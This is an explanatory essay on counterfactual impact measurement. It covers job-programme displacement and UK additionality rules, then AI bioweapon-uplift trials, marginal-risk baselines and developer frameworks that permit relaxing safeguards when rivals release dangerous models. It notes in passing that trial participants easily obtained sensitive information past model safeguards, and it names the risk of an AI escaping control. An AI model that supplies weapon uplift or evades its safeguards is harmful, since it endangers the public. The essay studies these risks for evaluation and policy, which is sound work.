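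Deciding whether to expand a program requires knowing the average effect on the people the expansion would bring in. In a later paper, Heckman and Vytlacil describe a general version, the mean effect of moving from one policy to another that gives people different incentives to take part. This effect is hard to estimate because the data must cover people at every level of reluctance the new policy would reach. But many reforms are small, and for those a marginal version is enough. An evaluator of the training course could estimate it by holding a lottery for a few extra places among the applicants who just missed out.

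The next person admitted to a job-training course can gain more than the average participant. If staff fill the course with people who would have found work anyway, the average gain is low, and the people they turned away might gain more from a place.

In this example the 301st person gains less because of who she is, and she would gain the same amount if the other 300 had stayed at home. The fourth research team, by contrast, added less because of what the other three had already found. The standard analysis of a trial ignores effects of one participant on another.

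### When one person's gain is another's loss

The analysis assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. This is the main part of the stable unit treatment value assumption. (The other part is that the treatment is the same for everyone who gets it, which was not true of "losing weight" in Levine's example.) Without the assumption, each person's outcome can depend on exactly who else takes part.

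Suppose 10,000 pupils compete for 1,000 university places, and tutoring doubles the chances of 50 of them from 10% to 20%. A trial would correctly measure a gain of 10 percentage points for those 50. But the five extra places they win come from the other 9,950 pupils, whose chances fall from 10% to 9.95%. No evaluator would notice a loss spread over so many pupils, even though it cancels the whole gain. If all 10,000 pupils hire tutors, each is back at 10%.

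*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a French experiment designed to measure such losses. The researchers used two lotteries to assign a programme that helped young graduates look for work. They sorted the areas served by 235 public employment offices, covering about half of France, into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, the first lottery decided which area would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible jobseekers. The second lottery chose which eligible jobseekers in each area would receive the offer.

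Eligible jobseekers were under 30, had at least a two-year degree, and had been out of work or underemployed for six months in a row or for 12 of the previous 18. Those who accepted the offer got a caseworker at a private agency, who was supposed to see them every week. The government paid the agency up to €2,100 per person, depending on the agency's bid. The government paid a quarter on enrolment, 40% when the client signed a job contract for at least six months, and the rest if the client was still employed six months later.

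The labour ministry surveyed the jobseekers eight months after the lottery. The main results cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. These are the differences, in percentage points, in the share who had found work:

| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| People offered the programme, against others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
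| People not offered it in those areas, against areas without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| People offered it, against areas without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have measured only the gain of 2.5 points. Most of that gap exists because people who weren't offered the programme did worse than they would have if the programme hadn't existed. The remaining 0.4 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

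Only 43% of the unemployed people who received an offer enrolled. Compared with jobseekers in areas without the programme, those who enrolled were 3.6 points more likely to have a stable job. The other 57% faced the same extra competition as everyone else. If they lost the same 2.1 points, the average effect across everyone who received an offer is roughly the 0.4 in the table.

Crépon and colleagues then calculated the programme's net effect. Of every 1,000 participants, 36 had a stable job because of the programme. But there were about 2,300 other eligible jobseekers in the same areas, and a loss of 2.1 points among them comes to 48 jobs. The best estimate is therefore a net loss of 12 jobs per 1,000 participants, though the margin of error easily includes zero. Someone who ignored displacement would have counted 57 extra jobs per 1,000 participants. Since the programme cost €585 more per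 person than the usual service, €100,000 would have seemed to buy 9.7 jobs. Even then, people would only have found those jobs about four months sooner, because the effect had vanished by the twelfth month.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than these totals make it look. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the 1.3-point loss isn't significant even at that level. The losses were clear among men and absent among women, which the researchers had not predicted and could not really explain. If participants were taking jobs from the untreated, the untreated should also have done steadily worse as the share of people offered the programme rose from 25% to 75%, but they did not. The experiment may have been too small to detect such a trend. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so going from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young jobseekers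 who were offered the programme by less than 10 points.

The pattern across places is more persuasive. In areas of high unemployment, among people who entered the study as the 2008 recession arrived, participants gained 14.5 points and the untreated lost 7.7. Elsewhere, participants gained 3.6 and the losses were too small to distinguish from zero. This fits a model in which employers don't create many more vacancies when jobseekers search harder. If jobs are scarce, better searching mostly moves a person ahead of other jobseekers. In more traditional models, employers respond by opening more vacancies and nobody loses out. An earlier study of a British scheme for unemployed young people found no significant effect on those left out, while an earlier one in Denmark found hints of a large effect.

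In the published version, Crépon and colleagues (2013) conclude that the programme had "very little net benefits". That seems fair, and if anything generous, because they had no data on ineligible jobseekers, some of whom may also have lost jobs to participants.

### From 100 jobs to 45

Governments can't run an experiment like this for every business park they subsidise, so their economists often rely on percentages. Suppose a grant supports 100 jobs in a town. If 40% of them would have existed anyway, 60 remain. If 25% of those 60 merely displace jobs at other local firms, that removes another 15:

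100 × (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.25) = 45.

The 25% applies to the 60 jobs, so it would be a mistake to add the percentages together and deduct 65.

British officials call the 40 jobs deadweight. MHCLG (2025), the UK's housing ministry, gives the example of a policy expected to deliver 1,000 homes, 400 of which would be built anyway. The ministry says those 400 may still be partly additional if the policy gets them built sooner, to a better standard or in a different place. Additionality therefore depends partly on timing, as it did for the French graduates.

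The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), which the government has since withdrawn as out of date, does the calculation in a different order. It deducts displacement from the jobs with the grant and from the jobs without it, then subtracts the second figure from the first. That gives 75 − 30, which is again 45. The order matters only if the displacement rate differs with and without the grant. If the rate were only 10% for the 40 jobs that would have existed anyway, the answer would be 75 − 36 = 39.

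The guide includes other adjustments that the 45 leaves out. Leakage is the share of the benefit that goes to people outside the target area or group. Substitution happens inside a firm, for example when an employer replaces one worker with another to collect a subsidy. The guide then adds a multiplier for the local spending that the new jobs generate. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's current manual for appraising public spending, keeps displacement, leakage and substitution. But it tells officials comparing options not to count the general boost to demand from public spending, since nearly any spending would produce it.

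A displacement rate of 25% is the default that the Homes and Communities Agency suggested for "low" displacement when no local evidence is available, and the agency warned against using such defaults without thinking about them. The rate also depends heavily on how large an area is considered. The guide reports an evaluation of City Challenge, an English regeneration programme, which estimated displacement from its commercial development projects at 17% within the target areas, 38% across the district, 71% across the county and 91% across the UK. Applied to the 60 jobs, those rates leave 50, 37, 17 and 5. Most of the jobs had moved from somewhere else. A regeneration agency might want that, but a finance minister shouldn't count those jobs as new.

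UK government officials must now normally assume that people leaving other jobs will fill all the jobs a proposal creates, so the national figure for the town's grant is zero. They can use the 45 only as a local figure. To claim an increase in the labour supply, they need compelling evidence and the signature of their organisation's chief economist. This assumption is a default rather than a finding, and it will sometimes be too harsh. But it puts the burden of proof on the people who want the money, which buyers of carbon offsets might also have wanted.

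Using the French displacement rates for the grant, or the grant's rates for the French coaching, would be a mistake. A grant creates vacancies, so it displaces most when workers are scarce and the new employer has to hire them away from someone else. Coaching helps people compete for existing vacancies, so it displaces most when jobs are scarce. A recession should therefore lower displacement from the grant and raise it from the coaching.

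### Contribution analysis

Some results have no comparison group. Suppose a country bans lead paint after a charity drafts a bill, a university tests paint from shops, a newspaper reports the results and an official pushes the bill through her ministry. There is only one country and one ban, so nobody can randomise any of these steps.

For cases like this, many evaluators use contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne set out in a 2001 article. The evaluator first writes down the programme's theory of change, the steps by which it was supposed to produce the result, and lists other possible causes. She then collects evidence on each step, writes an account of what the programme contributed, and gathers more evidence where the account is weak, to strengthen or revise it. In Mayne's view, a claim of contribution is reasonable if the theory is plausible, the programme ran as planned,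 the expected steps occurred, and the evaluator has examined the other influences.

In the lead paint case, she would check whether the ministry's bill used the charity's wording, whether officials had read the test results before deciding, and whether a trading partner had already demanded a ban. If the minister had promised the ban a year before the charity began work, the charity's story would fail. This evidence can show that an organisation's work was one of the causes and explain how it worked. Mayne later described such a programme as a necessary part of a package of causes that was sufficient as a whole, which is close to Rothman's component cause.

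Critics object that this lets everyone claim success. The charity, the university, the newspaper and the official could each commission a careful analysis and correctly conclude that they contributed to the ban. If the ban prevents 500 poisonings a year and each report claims all of them, a funder who adds up the reports will count 2,000.

Defenders can reply that nobody should add the four claims together, just as nobody should add the cancers due to smoking to those due to drinking. That answers the charge of double counting, but it tells a funder little about how much each organisation mattered, because "contributed" covers both an organisation without which the ban would have failed and one that brought it forward by a week. Evaluators also tend to write these accounts after a success, often for the organisation that wants the credit, and may never write one about the same charity's failed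 campaign in a neighbouring country.

An evaluator can make the claim more useful by estimating how much difference the charity made. Suppose the officials who handled the bill, including some with no reason to flatter the charity, think the ban would have come two years later without its draft. The charity's marginal contribution is then about 1,000 poisonings prevented. The estimate is rough, and it depends on the other three having done what they did. But a funder can compare it with the cost of the charity's work, which isn't possible with a claim that the charity "contributed". Charities that work towards the same goal rarely publish such a number, partly because it is usually smaller than the total.

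### What carries over to other claims

The same habits apply to claims beyond public programmes, and the easiest to adopt is stating the baseline. In an example from the Homes and Communities Agency, an area has 8,000 jobs before an intervention and 20,000 ten years later, an increase of 12,000. The intervention added 5,000 jobs if the area would have reached 15,000 without it, but 15,000 jobs if the area would have declined to 5,000. Two people who agree on everything that happened could therefore disagree threefold about the intervention's effect.

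Measuring spillovers requires a separate comparison group. The French researchers could measure displacement only because a fifth of their areas had no programme. If they had compared only participants and non-participants from the same towns, they would have missed it even with perfect random assignment, and a larger sample would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. Where evaluators cannot keep some areas out of a programme, they can at least ask who else wanted the same jobs, customers or places, and look at what happened to them.

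Multiplying the effect from a small trial by the whole population is riskier still. The people outside the trial may differ from those in it, as the reluctant trainees did. Universal adoption also changes the conditions that held during the trial. Tutoring worked for 50 pupils because the other 9,950 had no tutors. Multiplying can also make the estimate too low. A vaccine trial with a few thousand volunteers measures how well the vaccine protects the people who get it, but if nearly everyone gets it, the disease may stop spreading, which protects the unvaccinated too. A trial that gives a few people an AI model can likewise show how much better they do at a task than people without it, but not what happens when everyone has it, including the people whose job is to stop them.

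## What do uplift evaluations of AI models measure?

AI researchers call a trial like that an uplift trial. Its result depends on who takes part, what the comparison group is allowed to use, which tasks stand in for the harm, and how the researchers express the effect.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set tasks that need some of the same skills. Written questions are easy to mark but may test skills that matter little in a laboratory. Realistic tasks take weeks, and few people finish them. The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI, so the trial measures what a model adds to internet access.

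How large an uplift looks also depends on whether it is stated as a ratio or a difference. Raising someone's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 doubles it but adds a tenth of a percentage point. Raising it from 40% to 60% multiplies it by 1.5 but adds 20 points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk as a difference rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

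### The marginal-risk framework

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). The paper appeared during a dispute over open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. Critics had shown that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and defenders replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that both sides estimate marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of existing technologies, closed models or another stated baseline.

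Their framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. She then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states her assumptions and uncertainties. An uplift trial contributes only to the fourth step, the evidence of added risk.

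Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they stressed that this didn't make those studies wrong. In their own examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and nobody could withdraw the models once they were released. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024 and may not hold for newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, at developing exploits for such flaws.

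The framework doesn't include a comparison of a release's benefits and risks, and it covers only risks already identified. The phrase "or some other stated baseline" is a more lasting problem, because companies have since chosen different baselines.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but this didn't show whether a beginner could do laboratory work with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet,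 and the researchers blocked AI services on their computers, including the AI summaries in search results.

Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

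The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate. The researchers had expected far more successes, and they calculated that with so few, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

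The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further through almost every task, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The widely cited figure of roughly 1.4-fold uplift, which Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses, comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial. The model pools all five tasks and predicts the effect of AI on a typical task of this kind. The estimate is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a result for the planned outcome would have been.

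The figure also applies to a single task, not a whole project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. But the ratio estimated by the same statistical model for completing the three core tasks is 1.32. Multiplying the single-task figure across a long project could easily exaggerate the risk.

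### The user as well as the model

A trial like this measures how well people perform with a model, and some of them use it badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. This isn't good evidence that the models were useless, since participants who are struggling have more reason to ask for help.

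One of the trial's researchers makes the same distinction between what a model can do and what participants can get out of it, in a post on the website of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). The post suggests that trials may underestimate how useful a model is in the world, where people have months to learn and others build tools on top of it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release.

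AI helped participants much more in another trial, which used models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, mostly worked on one task each, either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

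The models alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes rejected good answers or failed to get them. Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place, whereas Hong's trial removed the classifiers. Even with the safeguards, 89.6% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. Because the studies behind the 4.16 and 1.42 figures differ in tasks, participants and safeguards, averaging them would be misleading. Most of the gap probably arises because a model can answer a written question for its user but can't yet do the physical lab work.

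Smaller trials provide less evidence about uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that found no statistically significant effect.

For the system card of its Mythos Preview model, released in 2026, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for virology work, which other experts marked. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol.

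Differences of about one failure are probably noise in trials this small, since taking the averages as precise would mean that the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 made the experts' plans worse. The fall to 4.3 is larger, but the trial still measured plans on paper. Only a laboratory trial could show whether experts can carry out better plans. According to METR's post, such trials would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

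### Compared with what?

In the Mythos Preview trials, the researchers compared the model with the internet and with earlier models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several such baselines that a company can choose from, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model.

Chen and Alaga, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

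Anthropic uses both baselines. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs how it handles catastrophic risks, has a threshold for models that can replace the rare experts whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new biological weapon. A footnote in the July 2026 version defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February uses a post-AI baseline, because it defines marginal risk as the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The report also gives the level of risk if every developer had similar models and practices, a collective effect that it calls absolute risk.

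A post-AI baseline rises with every release. If each new model adds 10% to the risk that existed just before it, the risk after n releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 3rd | 10% | 33% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases multiply the original risk by about 2.6. A company that refuses to release any model that adds more than 25% to a fixed pre-AI baseline would reject the third release. If it instead measures the 25% from the previous release, every model passes, however high the total risk climbs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

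Uplift trials make the problem worse, because small differences are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a task with the current model and 22% would succeed with its successor. Researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If ten successive models each raised the success rate by the same proportion, it would reach 52%, and a trial with fewer than 50 people in each group could detect the change from 20%. A company that tests each model only against its predecessor could run all ten trials in good faith, find no significant uplift in any of them, and miss that success had become 2.6 times as common.

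A pre-AI baseline avoids drift but ignores the other models people could use instead. If several dangerous models are already available to anyone, a trial that compares a new one with the internet alone may show large uplift, even though withholding it would barely reduce the risk. Counting all of a mine's emissions as avoidable is a similar mistake when other mines would replace most of the coal. Comparing against a pre-AI baseline is also becoming artificial. Hong's team had to block AI on the control group's computers, and four of the 76 reported using AI tools for the study anyway.

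The choice of baseline should therefore follow the decision. To judge whether one more release makes matters worse, a developer needs a post-AI baseline that includes only models people will really be able to use. To judge whether the world's defences are still adequate, a government needs to know how far the total has risen since those defences were designed. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. That seems a minimum, since a company could follow the first half of this advice in every report and still leave the total to someone else. (Some safety frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model.)

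### From a trial to the world

A novice who grows cells more successfully hasn't harmed anyone. To get from a trial to the risk that matters, one can write

expected harm per year = A × p × H,

where A is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the average harm from a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a success kills 50,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, it rises to 140. If AI also encourages twice as many people to try, it rises to 280. If health agencies then use AI to contain outbreaks and halve the deaths from each, it falls back to 140.

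An uplift trial can help estimate only p, and usually covers only some of the steps that p includes. Hong's participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate the rest. Analysts first use historical frequencies and case studies to estimate each factor for a world without language models, and then estimate how much the models change it. The method works best for crimes with a long record, such as fraud or hacking. There is no baseline without AI for the risk that an AI system escapes its developers' control.

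In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict Hong's results by judgement, before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group.

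The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus slightly more than double the risk in the world. These numbers fit a simple model in which people like the trial's novices account for a third of the risk, and the rest comes from sources that the uplift wouldn't affect, such as laboratory accidents:

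⅔ + 5 × ⅓ = 2.33, and 0.3% × 2.33 = 0.7%.

With a success rate of 50%, the same model gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3%. Their answers are at least coherent, but they are still opinions about an event with very little history. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For a real repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed.

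### The users who matter

A trial can measure the mean effect precisely and still miss most of the danger, because its volunteers may differ from the people who would attempt an attack. Suppose 1,000 people would try to make a weapon, and 990 of them are beginners who would fail with or without AI. The other ten have some training, and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 21%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 2.1, but the mean effect across all 1,000 people is only 0.2 percentage points. A trial of 150 people drawn at random from the 1,000 would include one or two of the trained ones and would almost certainly detect no effect. A trial of only beginners would correctly find no effect.

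Hong and colleagues studied novices, so they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They found no sign that the effect varied with reasoning ability, experience in biology or earlier use of AI. However, they could check this only among novices and only for growing cells, since too few people succeeded at the other tasks.

The relevant figure is the model's effect on people who would use its help in an attack. A trial's mean could be higher or lower than that, because the effect may vary between people, as it did in the training course whose keenest applicants gained most. The volunteers worked for eight weeks with a free laboratory, hourly pay and no need for secrecy. An attacker would have none of these advantages but might work for years.

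Real cases show what such people do with AI. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) judged how much AI had helped actors who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It defined uplift as how much more harm they did with AI than they would have done without it, and considered speed, scale and depth. With no control group, Anthropic's analysts had to imagine how the same people would have fared without the model. They could also assess only the cases they had detected, and the most capable users may be the best at avoiding detection.

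### Faster research

The same models might also speed up research, especially AI research. This is also uplift, but it helps a developer's own staff rather than an attacker, and the outcome measured is the rate of progress.

In a trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

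That result applied to the AI tools of early 2025, and METR later repeated the trial with newer ones. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial measured the average benefit only on the remaining ones. Uplift can therefore become harder to measure as it grows, because people will no longer agree to join the comparison group.

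When AI speeds up coding, it speeds up a laboratory's overall progress by less. If a researcher spends 40% of her time on code and AI doubles her speed at it, work that took 100 hours now takes 80, so she is 1.25 times as productive. Progress also needs computing power to run experiments. In the earlier example, output was the square root of the product of machines and researchers. If AI makes each researcher twice as productive and the number of machines stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1.41. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double output.

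Anthropic's policy makes the same point in a footnote. One of its thresholds for automated research is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which it spells out as double the rate. Doubling means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at baseline. If capability normally grew as much as it would from a ninefold increase in effective computing power each year, then the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The policy says this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. (The threshold also applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.)

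Anthropic measures the doubling against two baselines, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Both baselines exclude significant help from AI, so they don't rise as AI improves. But a model has to double both, so the test could miss a large effect. Suppose unaided progress would have slowed to half its fastest rate because the easy discoveries were gone, and AI keeps it at the old pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but the test wouldn't be met because progress would be no faster than before.

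The policy also requires it to be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. These causes are complements, so their shares overlap. If a company doubles its machines while AI doubles its researchers' productivity, output in the square-root example doubles. With only one of these changes, it would have risen by 41%, so each change has a last-in gain of 59 of the 100 percentage points. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could credit the machines with as much justification as its critics could credit the AI. Requiring only that a substantial role for AI be plausible is a sensible way to limit that argument.

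Anthropic's evidence has been less rigorous than its definition. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, mainly because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its tests could no longer be used to distinguish between the models, so it relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the original version of the report, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

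METR criticised the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer choices. It also cited its earlier research on how badly people judge such matters, and the programmers in its 2025 trial are an example. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to about 17% of the staff could still disagree, and even a unanimous staff could be wrong. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could fully automate it. METR still accepted the rating because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

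Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had seen signs of acceleration in its models' ability to conduct research, although progress had not met the doubling test. The apparent progress of Model 2, a model Anthropic assessed and kept for internal use, depended heavily on the measure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5 on an index of general capabilities, but it scored 62.8% against Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. The doubling test tracks general capabilities, so a model that is unusually good at research might affect it only later, through the models it helps to build.

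## Does a model add little risk if rival models are already dangerous?

Some developers use a post-AI baseline to justify safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. They argue that attackers could use the rival's model anyway, so strict safeguards on one more model would prevent little. This is the second premise of the excuse Glover examined, namely that the outcome would have been just as bad without the act.

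### What the policies allow

In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, reviewed the thirteen safety frameworks that AI developers had published. Its brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, finds that at least six of them compare a model's risk with the risk from rivals' models, openly or by implication. Two of the six companies, Microsoft and Amazon, only measure how much more a model helps than other available tools do, and Microsoft includes open-weight models among those tools.

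OpenAI has the most explicit clause. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do this only after confirming that the risk has really changed and judging that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

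Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that allows it to protect a model's weights less strictly if publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security. It also wrote in the September version that some measures help society only if every relevant developer takes them. Google has since issued version 3.1 of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

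Security measures against theft are often complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are in place. Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models and a thief needs only one copy. Securing four of the models doesn't prevent the theft if the thief can take the fifth, so the measures work only once all five are secured. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and all five may stay insecure unless they agree to act together.

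Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This last-in test fails when the outcome is overdetermined, because if either of two models would enable the same attack, neither is critical. Similarly, no single one of the ten people who published copies of GPT-2 made a difference. GovAI notes that Meta doesn't explain how it applies the test.

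Anthropic's position has changed the most. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 its policy allowed this whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk itself, and promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

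In the 2026 policy, Anthropic commits only to measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do. It dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and now presents the stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development.

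Anthropic also promises in its policy to match careful rivals. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will make a case at least as strong, and delay its own models until it can. This is the kind of conditional promise that could get the five insecure developers to act. Anthropic will also hold itself to a strict standard if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

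OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has evidence about a rival, so the strict safeguards stay in place when little is known about the competition. Anthropic, by contrast, needs evidence about its rivals before these rules require it to meet the stricter standard, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether the rules apply. In those cases, the stricter standard is optional.

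### When would the total stay the same?

Consider misuse. Let B be the number of attackers whom a developer's safeguards stop from using its model, and let d be the fraction of them who get equally good help from a rival's model instead. If the developer removes its safeguards, the number of attackers who get help rises by

(1 − d) × B.

The argument for relaxing safeguards works only if the displacement, d, is close to 1. Coal companies made the same claim in court, arguing that other mines would replace all their coal.

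Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with a weapon. Seventy of them start with a popular model that refuses, and 30 start with a rival that has no safeguards. Of the 70, 40 switch to the rival and 30 give up, so 70 people get help in total. If the popular model's developer drops its safeguards because the rival exists, all 100 get help. Displacement is 57% (40 of the 70 people refused), and removing the safeguards increases the number of people who get help by 43%.

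GovAI's brief identifies three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same: the two models are equally capable, attackers know about the dangerous rival, and they can easily switch to it. GovAI considers the last two questionable, though it thinks switching is probably easy in most cases. An attacker may just use the best-known model. OpenAI's promise to announce any change to its safeguards is sensible for other reasons, but attackers could learn from the announcements which rival to try.

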